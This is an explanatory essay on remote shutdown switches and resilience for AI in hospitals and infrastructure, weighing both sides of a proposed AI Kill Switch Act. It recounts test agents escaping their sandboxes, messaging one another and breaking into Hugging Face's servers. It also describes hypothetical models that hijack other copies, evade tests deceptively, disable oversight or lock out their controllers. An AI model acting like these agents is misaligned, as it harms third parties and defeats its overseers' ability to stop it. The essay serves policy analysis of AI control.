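# Remote Shutdown and Resilience in Safety-Critical AI

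## How a deployed AI system can be switched off from afar

Remote revocation means shutting down or restricting a deployed AI system from outside the site where people use it. The switch holder is whoever can do this, which may be the system's developer, the maker of the device it runs in, the cloud company that owns the servers, or a government with power over any of them. The dependent operator is the hospital, taxi fleet, water utility or private person that relies on the system.

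Lawmakers and journalists mostly call a mechanism for shutting down an AI system remotely a "kill switch". Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point to precursors in refineries and chemical plants, where emergency systems halt a process when conditions turn hazardous. In a factory, the people who press the switch work on site, whereas the person who can switch off an AI system may be in another country and know little about what the system is doing for its operator at that moment.

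Safety also depends on resilience, the ability of a service to keep working, or to fail without serious harm, when it loses a part it depends on. The same system can need both remote shutdown and resilience. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read doctors' notes and draw up each patient's list of medicines and doses. On Monday the developer sends out a faulty update, and the system starts to drop decimal points, so that 2.5 milligrams becomes 25. No single hospital sees enough errors to be sure of the cause, but the developer can be sure because it has complaints from thirty hospitals. Its safest response is to stop the system everywhere within minutes. By Thursday the developer has repaired the fault, but a digger cuts the cable between the hospital and the developer. If the system stops then, even though the software is working, the pharmacists lose the lists for every ward at once. Unless the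 hospital has a fallback (people, an older version or a separate system that can take over), some patients will get their drugs late and some may get the wrong ones.

### Four forms of deployment

Where the software runs and what it needs from its maker mostly determine whether anyone outside the hospital could have stopped the system on Monday.

The simplest case is a model that the hospital reaches over the internet, sending the notes to the developer's servers and getting the lists back. Every request passes through machines that the developer or its cloud company controls, so either of them can stop the service from the next request onward. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on how simple a local cutoff is: "You literally unplug a cable." This is much harder for anyone who doesn't own the cable. Colgan, Bradley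 and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, considered how US officials might cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control, and concluded that neither federal nor state authorities could do it both quickly and lawfully. Even cutting the grid connection might not stop the system, since on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost theirs.

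A system that runs on a hospital's own computer can also depend on its maker if it has to check in over a control link, the connection that carries the maker's permissions and orders. Microsoft sells packaged versions of its AI services, called containers, that customers run on their own machines. One of them does roughly the job in the example, picking out drug names and doses from clinical text. According to Microsoft's *Use Text Analytics for health containers*, the company cannot see the content of the notes, but the software will not start without a key and a billing address from the customer's Microsoft account. A hospital that keeps all its patient data in the building can therefore still lose the system if it loses the account. Microsoft does not give the number of hours a container can run without a connection. It says only that customers are not licensed to run one unconnected,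 which gives a hospital little to plan around, although the company does offer separate containers for disconnected use.

A stop order can reach a device of this kind in seconds if its link to the maker works. Otherwise, the maker has to wait for the device to miss a check-in, and check-in intervals vary widely. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could require a message every minute. Azure Local, Microsoft's system for running a customer's own servers, has to connect at least once every 30 days, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025).

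Other operators install a model on machines they control and keep no link to its developer. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told a US appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed its models, it had no visibility into them, no technical ability to control them and no kill switch, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. The models were on classified military networks, and the lawsuit concerned the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk (Newsday, 2026). Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, since a company that cannot reach into a network cannot sabotage it, but the claim is also what one would expect of a closed network. Only the operator can switch off a model on such a network. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* puts the time needed to swap one model for another there at minutes. Retraining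 the people who had come to rely on Claude takes much longer, and the department allowed six months for the change.

The last form is the open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download and run them. OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that once it had released the two models, it would have no possibility of adding safeguards or revoking access if attackers altered them. A website can take the files down, but copies already downloaded remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install one. If a hospital runs its own copy, only the hospital can switch that copy off, which it can do in seconds.

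Some operators of open-weight models can still be cut off remotely. A hospital that rents such a model from a cloud company uses it over the internet, and the company can end that access. This is why the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) names distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy these models as the main remaining points of control. Neither offers control over a model on a private machine, where Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that there is no network supervisor and no shared means of monitoring.

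### From slowing a system to ending it

A switch holder usually has more choices than on and off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, catalogued the measures open to a developer who still controls access to a model. The main ones, from mildest to most severe, would look like this to the hospital:

| Measure | What the switch holder does | What the hospital notices |
|---|---|---|
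| Slowing | Caps the number of requests per minute or hour | Lists arrive late at busy times |
| Removing one function | Filters one kind of output, or blocks the use of outside tools | The system lists medicines but no longer gives doses |
| Suspending one account | Refuses all requests from one customer | This hospital loses the service; the others notice nothing |
| Returning to an earlier version | Puts the previous model back for everyone | The lists are a little worse, but the decimal points are back |
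| Ending service to everyone | Withdraws the model, or cuts power to its servers | Every hospital needs its fallback at the same moment |

The rows are ordered by their effect on all users combined. For the one hospital whose account the developer suspends, though, the third row is as bad as the last. The best choice for Monday's fault, going back a version, is fairly far down the table. It removes the error and leaves the lists, but it works only if the developer has kept the earlier version and that version doesn't have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues allow for cases where nobody can tell whether it does, and the developer has to withdraw several versions at once.

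Large providers already have much of this in place. Ansari reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026 and found that all four partly cover the range of measures. For instance, under its usage policy, Anthropic escalates from throttling a customer to suspending and then terminating access, and OpenAI gives notice by email before it retires a model.

The providers' documents don't cover how to spare the people who would suffer most from a stop. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer that finds criminals misusing its model and caps requests for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies. The developer calls safety-critical customers who are not on that list to discuss fallbacks. In a companion scenario, the developer rejects the exemption because attackers could break into the approved accounts,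 and withdraws the model from all users. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a shutdown may lead to loss of life in certain industries. A narrow measure also requires a switch holder who can sort its users. Anthropic could not do this in June 2026, when a US order to bar foreign nationals led it to withdraw two models from everyone. Perez (2026) opens *The Law of Stop* with this episode.

### Fail-closed and fail-open

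When a hospital's AI system checks in with its maker and gets no reply, a cable may have been cut, the maker may have revoked the hospital's permission and stopped answering, or the maker may have sent an urgent stop order that never arrived. The device receives nothing in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish them. If the maker signs its stop orders, the device can verify any that arrive, but signing doesn't help when the connection is lost or the maker stops answering.

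So the designer has to decide beforehand what the device will do if it loses the control link. A fail-closed device stops, like Nitzberg's chip, which needs its message every minute. A fail-open device keeps running, as a pacemaker keeps pacing when the bedside monitor loses its connection.

Each choice carries its own error. A fail-open device risks a missing stop: the developer has recalled a dangerous system and it runs on regardless. A fail-closed device risks a wrongful stop, a shutdown that should not have happened, whether the cause is accident, misjudgment, coercion or attack. A little arithmetic shows what the choice turns on. Let *p* be the probability that a lost link conceals a revocation, *R* the harm if a revoked system keeps running, and *S* the harm if a sound system stops. Failing closed does less harm on average when

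*pR* > (1 − *p*)*S*

Cables break and servers crash much more often than makers revoke a system's permission to run. If one in a thousand lost links conceals a revocation, failing closed is the better choice only when *R* is more than 999 times as large as *S*. *R* may well be that large for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but this is harder to believe for a program that lists medicines, at least in a hospital with no fallback.

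The problem with this calculation is that *p* is not fixed. Someone can deliberately block the link, either to keep a fail-open system running after its recall or to stop a hospital that relies on a fail-closed one.

*S* is easier to influence, since it depends on whether the system has a safe state, a condition in which it causes no further danger once it has stopped. A car parked off the road is in a safe state. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", though Perez complains that legal instruments rarely define the term. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) applies a related engineering distinction to the protection systems around particle accelerators. A fail-safe system withdraws permission and ends the hazardous operation, while a fault-tolerant one keeps working after a part has failed. Stopping an accelerator is nearly always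 right because it is harmless without a beam, but stopping a system that provides a hospital ward's medicine lists can endanger patients.

Some designs combine failing open and failing closed. An expiring permission lets a device run for a set time unless the switch holder renews it, so a device that loses contact fails open until the permission expires and then fails closed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that work this way, with licences that last for days to leave time to repair a broken link. It also lists a less obvious danger, which is that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys that generate the licences would permanently disable the chips. The keys would be a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops everything that depends on it.

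A designer can also have the system do less instead of stopping. In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), which deals with the control of AI data centres, the operator lists low-risk actions at deployment, and the system may take only those when the simulation that normally checks each action is down. For robots, *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) recommends going back to the last recorded version when an update fails halfway, because a robot arm can't keep working with half of a new grasping skill the way a web service can keep running half-updated while its operator decides what to do. These measures make the choice between the two errors less stark, and they require someone to plan for the failure in advance.

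Even with a working link, people can fail to use the switch or use it when they shouldn't. Perez gives the example of the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked button. He died ten days later. The opposite mistake is just as easy, since anyone can press the button for no reason, and the sudden halt can injure people on the steps.

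People take three positions on who should be able to switch off AI in hospitals, vehicles and infrastructure. The first is that developers should keep a remote off switch, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend, because some dangers appear only after deployment and the operator may be the last to see them. The second is that a switch in someone else's hands is itself a hazard to any service that people's lives depend on. The lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue this in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The third is that the operator should control the off switch on site, with outside permissions that expire slowly and a fallback that staff have practised. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) describes an approach that has something in common with this, at hospitals that now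 design an AI tool's off switch before they launch the tool.

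## The case for keeping a remote off switch

People who want developers to keep a remote off switch argue that a faulty AI model has the same fault in every hospital that uses it, whereas pumps wear out one at a time. If tests before release can't catch every such fault, someone has to be able to stop all the copies together. Usually only the developer sees enough of the pattern to do that, as with the missing decimal points. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, "Advanced AI models should never be deployed without a reliable off switch."

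### Disabling a stolen tank

The idea of building a remote off switch into something dangerous before handing it over predates today's AI. In the summer of 2014, the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with enough American equipment for three army divisions, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. ISIS then used these weapons to take the Mosul Dam from less well-armed Kurdish fighters. In *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, published in Scientific American, Harvard internet law scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out that the owner of a stolen iPhone could disable it remotely, and asked why the owner of a stolen tank could not.

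Zittrain proposed an expiring permission. After a set date, a tank or missile would work only if it had received a coded renewal from a satellite. Renewals would go out routinely unless someone had stolen the weapon. In Slashdot's *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons*, Zittrain suggested renewing every six months or so, which would give an army that lost contact with its own tanks months to restore it. A thief couldn't keep a tank running by jamming the signal, as he could if the switch depended on receiving a stop order.

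It was less clear who should hold the switch. If the army that received the weapons held it, the Iraqi government could have disabled the tanks ISIS paraded after capturing Mosul. If the supplying government held it, weapons would become "a service rather than a product", and Zittrain expected many buyers to go elsewhere. The last candidate was the UN Security Council, where China or Russia would usually veto using the switch.

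Most commercial AI already works like the weapons in the second arrangement, since the customer buys a service that the supplier can end. But disabling a captured tank is easier to justify than shutting down a hospital's AI system. ISIS had no right to the tanks, and the people in their path would only have gained if the tanks had stopped. A hospital has a right to use its AI system, and its patients depend on that system.

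Zittrain, a self-described sceptic of kill switches, saw problems even in the easier case of weapons such as tanks. An enemy might hack the switch and stop an army's tanks in the middle of a battle. Tanks start without a key because crews easily lose keys on a battlefield, and armies accept some risk of theft in return. A government that trusts its kill switch might also supply more weapons than it otherwise would, which would leave everyone worse off if thieves learned to bypass the switch. O'Brien and colleagues similarly worried that AI developers under pressure from competitors might play down risks before release and rely too heavily on their ability to restrict the model afterwards.

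### What tests before release miss

In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues made the fullest argument for keeping a remote off switch. They wrote that tests for dangerous capabilities were immature and that nobody could test every use customers would find. Some dangers appear only when a model is connected to other software or targeted by determined attackers outside the laboratory. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

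A model can also become more dangerous after release without any change to the model itself. In a hypothetical case from *Deployment Corrections*, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour, because customers have asked for it. Programs that string the model's answers together into long tasks used to hit the limit a few minutes into each hour, but now they work. Some people soon use them to destabilise a small country's government, and others to hunt for US chipmakers' trade secrets. A test before release, under the old limit, would probably have missed this. *Deployment Corrections* warns that such discoveries can come long after release, when other companies have already built the model into their products. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), from the same institute, repeats the argument and the list of measures, so it doesn't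 count as independent support.

Another invented case shows what a central team can see. A user asks one copy of a model to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, that copy intercepts requests meant for other copies and replaces them with pieces of its own problem. At first, about 15% of requests get irrelevant replies. People read only about a tenth of those replies, because other software consumes the rest, so at most 1.5% of all replies can draw a complaint. The service stops automatically when complaints reach 3%, which can't happen until the fault has spread to about 30% of requests.

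A single customer would have trouble telling this from an ordinary glitch. The developer's security team looks at many customers' traffic together and notices that the stray requests all concern biological data. The team asks a few customers, who confirm that they didn't send the requests. By five in the morning the team has concluded that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down for everyone without waiting for permission.

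This is a persuasive case for a central switch, but the automatic stop exempts a short list of essential users, who keep getting irrelevant replies to about 15% of their requests while the team investigates. If those users include a hospital, its staff need a way to stop using the system themselves.

### What the developer owes its customers

O'Brien and colleagues advised developers and safety-critical customers to agree in advance on a fallback in case the developer withdraws a model. They recommended that the contract require the customer to have a fallback and protect a developer that restricts the model in an emergency. They also advised developers to keep records of which customers their staff should call first.

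Some of the advice is meant to reduce the financial pressure against a shutdown. Contracts that guarantee the service will run for a certain share of the time should make an exception for emergencies, since otherwise the developer may feel pressure to put a dangerous model back into service. The developer should also work out beforehand what refunds it would owe, so that the cost doesn't deter it from shutting the model down. For a few decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues thought that limiting AI's role in the first place might be safer than relying on a fallback.

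All this depends on customers keeping to their contracts. O'Brien and colleagues concede that some will build a poor backup anyway. The contract may then protect the developer from a lawsuit, but it won't help a patient. They also expect developers to grow more reluctant to stop a model as more customers depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone had built anything on either by then.

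### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, supporters of the switch got a real case to cite. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It ran them as agents (programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own) in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). Some of the test problems may have had no known solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents that got stuck got onto the internet through a service meant for installing software. They left messages for one another there and looked for the answers elsewhere. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, seemed a likely place to find the answers, and the agents broke into its servers.

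Two staff members of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the three found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 had exchanged messages.

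Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems. The agents' last action came on 13 July, after the company's security team had cut network access, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports. When Hugging Face announced the break-in three days later, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it had ended and eleven days after it had begun. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) cites the delay as a reason to doubt that OpenAI could monitor its agents responsibly.

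OpenAI had had earlier chances to stop them. The dates below come from the blog post and technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
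| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic knocked out the service they were using for messages | Staff took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | Staff stopped the tests |
| 23–29 July | Staff locked down the whole family of models | Training and use of the main model ended on 25 July; staff found and stopped one more version on 29 July |

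This is weaker evidence for a remote off switch than it seems. OpenAI was testing the agents on its own systems, with the safeguards that protect its public products turned off, and no customer depended on the agents. OpenAI could also already stop them. In June its staff traced the suspicious activity to the test and decided to let the test continue. They did not understand what they were seeing, and a legal duty to keep a switch would not have changed that.

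The incident does support the position in another respect, because Hugging Face could throw the agents out of its own systems but couldn't switch them off. Between 13 and 19 July, agents went on to attack OpenAI's internal network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. They had also got into accounts on other companies' services, and those companies could have done no more than Hugging Face did. Only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and it stopped the tests within about a day of recognising the problem.

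Even then, finding every copy took longer. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. One version turned up on 29 July, six days after staff had reported the rest of the family shut down, even though OpenAI was searching its own systems.

OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants shutdown for severe problems to be fully automatic. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that estimate is for the monitoring in place in August, after it had spent weeks studying what went wrong.

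### The bill's supporters

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the federal government order developers to use it. Lieu argues in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport systems, and that powerful systems may resist attempts to stop them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, adds that models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers.

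Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues more simply that no law guarantees that a developer can shut down its most powerful systems, and that Congress should fix this before a crisis. This seems the strongest of the supporters' reasons, because it doesn't depend on the Hugging Face incident. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network thinks developers that can stop their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets, because "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." That may be true of some hospitals, but a hospital would be buying a system with an off switch controlled by someone else, whereas a driver controls the car's brakes.

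The bill's graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, resembles the one in *Deployment Corrections*. The sponsors may not have borrowed it, since the 2023 paper itself drew on standard practice in computer security. Their summary lists only throttling, suspension and shutdown. It omits a return to an earlier version, which would have been the best remedy for the hospital with the missing decimal points.

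Lieu has also compared the bill to crash testing for cars, in an interview reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). A product recall would be a closer comparison, because crash tests look for faults before a car goes on sale, whereas Lieu went on to describe a developer that discovers a serious flaw in its finished model and must be able to shut the model down.

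### Models that nobody can recall

In the same interview, Lieu conceded that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, since people can change them once they are released. Lieu called this "a difficult problem" and didn't rule out including such models in an alert system later.

O'Brien and colleagues had accepted the same limit in 2023, calling their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models. One of their cases suggests that the problem can spread to closed models. A company's most powerful model leaks, and people use it to write prompts that defeat the filters on a rival's closed model. The rival then has to withdraw its product from everyone, while the leaked model stays in circulation. O'Brien and colleagues also feared that open models would soon match whatever a careful developer had withdrawn.

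They therefore recommended that developers keep control over access to their most capable models and look for ways to let outsiders study a model without publishing its weights. Anyone who thinks every powerful model needs a remote off switch has to oppose the open release of such models, or at least accept it as an exception.

Hugging Face's experience shows the harm such a rule could do. Its staff first sent records of the attack to commercial models over the internet for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines instead. Hugging Face said this was no argument against safety measures on commercial models, but it advised other defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before they need it.

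## The case against an off switch held by someone else

Hugging Face's investigators had no way to overrule the filters that blocked their requests, even though nobody intended to hinder them. Opponents of remote off switches expect something similar to happen to hospitals and power grids. They argue that attackers will try to capture the switch, that whoever holds it gains power over everyone who relies on the system, and that it won't work on the AI that most needs stopping. These arguments are independent of one another.

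### A target for attackers

By 2008, companies and governments were looking for ways to control devices that other people owned. OnStar, an in-car communications service, was about to let police turn off a car's engine remotely. Microsoft had applied for a patent on broadcast orders that would silence phones in restaurants and turn them off in hospitals. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch* (2008), objected that such control would require "a nearly flawless hierarchical system of authority". Someone would have to decide which devices could give orders to which others, who could override an order, and who could reverse that override. A burglar might send a "no photography" order to a security camera. The police might want controllers that could limit any device, and Schneier thought some would inevitably fall into the wrong hands.

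Schneier allowed that remote control was easier to secure in closed, specialised systems, such as OnStar or military hardware. A developer that stops its own model on its own servers is close to that case. Remote control is harder to secure in a hospital that buys AI tools from a dozen makers, each with its own control link and staff who can send a stop order.

In 2010, Britain was planning to replace 47 million gas and electricity meters with smart meters that energy companies could turn off remotely. The companies wanted the switch so that they could move customers who didn't pay their bills to prepayment without going to court, according to *Who controls the off switch?*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge University's security researchers. The post announced a paper by Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, who thought the switch would expose the whole country to a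 new kind of attack.

The Register's *Smart meters pose hacker kill-switch risk, warn boffins* (2010) describes Anderson and Fuloria's scenario, in which a hostile government or terrorist group wants to cut off a country's electricity. Before smart meters, it would have had to attack power stations or transmission lines, which were increasingly well defended. Now it can attack the meters instead. It needs the cryptographic keys that authenticate commands, and either the command that interrupts the supply or a way to send the meters new software. A meter carries out any correctly signed command, whoever sent it. Anderson and Fuloria added that a software error, perhaps during an update, could cause similar damage without any attacker, and that the damage would be worst in winter.

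A shared off switch is dangerous because an attacker who captures it can stop every system at once. Suppose each of a hundred hospitals has a 1% chance each year that an attacker stops its AI system for a day. On average, one hospital a year loses its system, and its neighbours can take some of its patients. Now suppose all the hospitals depend on one switch, which an attacker has a 1% chance of capturing each year. The average is still one hospital a year, but all hundred lose their systems together, about once a century, and no neighbour can help. A central switch therefore has to be much harder to capture than a single hospital's system is to stop, just to keep patients as safe as before.

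Anderson and Fuloria wanted two safeguards in place before the meters went into homes: a local override, so that a household could restore its own supply, and shared control, so that no party could turn off the meters alone. Both suit electricity meters well, because the worst result of leaving a meter on is usually an unpaid bill, but they suit AI less well. If a hospital can override a stop order, its pharmacists may restart the system that drops decimal points, since they have seen too few errors to believe the developer. Shared control would have delayed the team leader in *Deployment Corrections* who shut a model down without waiting for permission.

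The best reply to the security argument is that most of these systems can already be shut down remotely through their update mechanism. *The iPhone kill switch* (Zittrain, 2008) describes the phone's kill switch as just one part of Apple's ability to reprogram the phone remotely. Someone who can send an update to a hospital's AI system can stop it or do worse, such as making it give wrong doses. Leaving out the stop command doesn't remove that danger. Refusing all updates would, but then nobody could fix the system's known security holes remotely.

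This reply works for any system that takes updates over a control link, but not for a model on a closed network, where a switch would give attackers a new way in. Even on a system that already takes updates, a stop command can add some risk, because an emergency switch is useful only if someone can press it quickly, whereas a company may test an update for days before sending it.

### Power over the people who depend on it

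Even if no attacker steals the switch, its rightful holder can misuse it. Zittrain described the iPhone as "tethered" to its vendor, meaning that the customer owned the phone but Apple could still change what it did. Schneier gave an example in another 2008 essay, *Lock-In*. In September 2007, Apple released an update that erased software it hadn't authorised and left unusable some phones whose owners had unlocked them to use another phone network. Apple did this to enforce its own rules, although the phones had been no danger to anyone.

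A Boing Boing review of Zittrain's book *The Future of the Internet*, which Daisey (2008) reposted, complains that makers design tethered devices "to treat their owners as attackers". This connects the argument about power to the one about security, because an owner who can't interfere with the maker's remote orders can't interfere with an intruder's either.

The holder of an off switch can gain from it without using it. A hospital that would have to cancel operations without its AI system will accept a steep price rise, or a change in how the supplier uses its data, to keep the system running. The more a shutdown would harm the hospital (*S* in the earlier calculation), the more the supplier can demand. A good fallback reduces that harm, which makes the hospital less vulnerable to threats as well as to accidents such as a broken cable.

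The same worry arises between countries. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, argues that the US bill would reinforce European fears that Washington could shut down American technology at will. Europe is already developing alternatives to reduce its reliance on US companies. In June 2026, the US order about foreign nationals led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, giving those fears a concrete example. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the order showed the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

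The risk of losing customers may deter a company from abusing the switch if it hopes to sell to the same hospitals next year, although a hospital can't replace a system quickly. That risk is less likely to deter a government in a crisis. Arms buyers might refuse to buy more tanks, but that wouldn't help an army whose existing tanks had already stopped.

Lieu, the bill's sponsor, gives a better answer by arguing that the power exists whether or not Congress passes a law. He points out that the Commerce Department had to improvise in June with a trade rule not designed for AI emergencies. The rule defined no thresholds of risk and offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu writes. This is persuasive against anyone who thinks defeating the bill would leave Washington without a switch. It is less persuasive for a hospital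 in Lyon, which would depend on American officials either way. A new power to order shutdowns also would not remove the old one unless Congress limited what Commerce can do under trade law.

### An AI that locks out its controllers

In a Washington Examiner article, Bambauer and Nguyen argue that a kill switch wouldn't solve the problem its supporters worry about and would bring new dangers to infrastructure. The article opens with an AI that has disabled air traffic control across the United States while planes are in the air and is trying to bring down the electricity grid. Its controllers can't stop it because it has changed the passwords on its servers. Bambauer and Nguyen consider such scenarios science fiction and a poor basis for law. They want regulators to concentrate on rigorous testing, secure design and resilience.

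Their scenario does expose a weakness in the switch. If the stop order has to pass through servers that the AI controls, a legal duty to maintain the switch achieves nothing. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who takes the danger of runaway AI very seriously, told CNN in September 2026 that a kill switch won't hold up in the long run (The News International, *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI*, 2026). According to Axios, researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

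But most systems that need stopping don't resist. The program that drops decimal points doesn't detect that anyone wants to turn it off, and neither does a model that criminals are misusing or an update that makes a delivery robot turn the wrong way. OpenAI's staff could still stop their agents after the agents had gained administrator access. That is only mildly reassuring, because an AI trying to stay on might have used the same access to resist. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping a model's shutdown controls on separate equipment that the model can't reach.

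The law could also fail because, as CyberScoop notes, the draft bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking skills, so the bill might not have covered the incident that its supporters cite. Its sponsors could fix this by limiting the exemption to tests that stay inside the developer's own systems.

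The objections that hackers will capture the switch and that it won't stop a rogue AI could both be right. A rogue AI might defend itself against a stop order, while a hospital's medicine program would immediately obey a forged one, so the switch would work best on the systems that nobody should stop.

### The Clipper chip

Opponents of kill switches often compare them to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls and data, but with each encrypted call it also sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Officials could use that block, together with keys the government held in reserve, to decrypt the call.

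In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in this back door that let users forge the access field. The receiving chip tested the field with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random fields until one passed. The chips would then encrypt the call as usual, but the government couldn't read it. The flaw didn't let strangers listen in, so CyberScoop is wrong to say that it let unauthorised people exploit the back door. The flaw is therefore better evidence that a control required by the government may fail against determined people than that criminals will capture it.

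CyberScoop acknowledges another limit to the comparison. Clipper weakened secrecy, whereas a kill switch weakens availability, so a system may be down when people need it. Someone who stole Clipper keys could have listened to calls for years unnoticed, and no one can take back a secret once it is out. A hospital notices a wrongful shutdown within minutes and can often restore the system the same day, but in those hours a patient may come to harm that a restart doesn't undo. Clipper's critics therefore had reason to worry most about preventing theft, while for a kill switch, quick recovery and a working fallback matter just as much as prevention.

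The most important difference is that Clipper created access that would not otherwise have existed. Without it, two people with good encryption could talk privately, and no phone company could let the government listen. A developer can already shut down a model on its own servers, and could still do so if the AI Kill Switch Act were defeated.

### What a legal duty adds

The argument over a law should therefore turn on what the law would change. Let *D* be the harm each year from faults that a remote stop could prevent, *e* the share of that harm that the switch actually prevents, and *W* the yearly harm from wrongful stops. A switch does more good than harm when *eD* is greater than *W*. The risks of capture and coercion increase *W*, and an AI that can lock out its controllers reduces *e*. If the developer already has a switch, however, most of *eD* and *W* are there before Congress does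 anything. A legal duty is worthwhile only if

(increase in *e*) × *D* > increase in *W*

For a model on the developer's servers, both increases could be small. The law might make the switch more reliable by requiring a company to maintain one it would otherwise neglect. The added risk comes mainly from letting someone else order a shutdown. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* says the bill would give this authority to the Department of Homeland Security. The developer would need a fast way to receive and carry out government orders, and an intruder could forge an order or an official could send a mistaken one. A developer can take an hour to question a strange request from its own staff, but it may have less freedom to question an order it is legally required to obey.

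CyberScoop claims that the bill would build kill switches into the infrastructure the whole economy depends on. This overstates what would change for a bank or water company that already uses a hosted model. The claim is stronger for systems that have no remote switch today, such as a closed model that an operator runs on a disconnected network. If the duty covered these systems, the developer would have to add a control link to machines that are safe from remote orders partly because they lack one. That could greatly increase *W*. Klaassen and Frazier complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains unclear what a kill switch would shut off, who would use it, and when. Whether the law affects a hospital with a disconnected system depends on what the switch would have to shut off.

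### The dispute over chips

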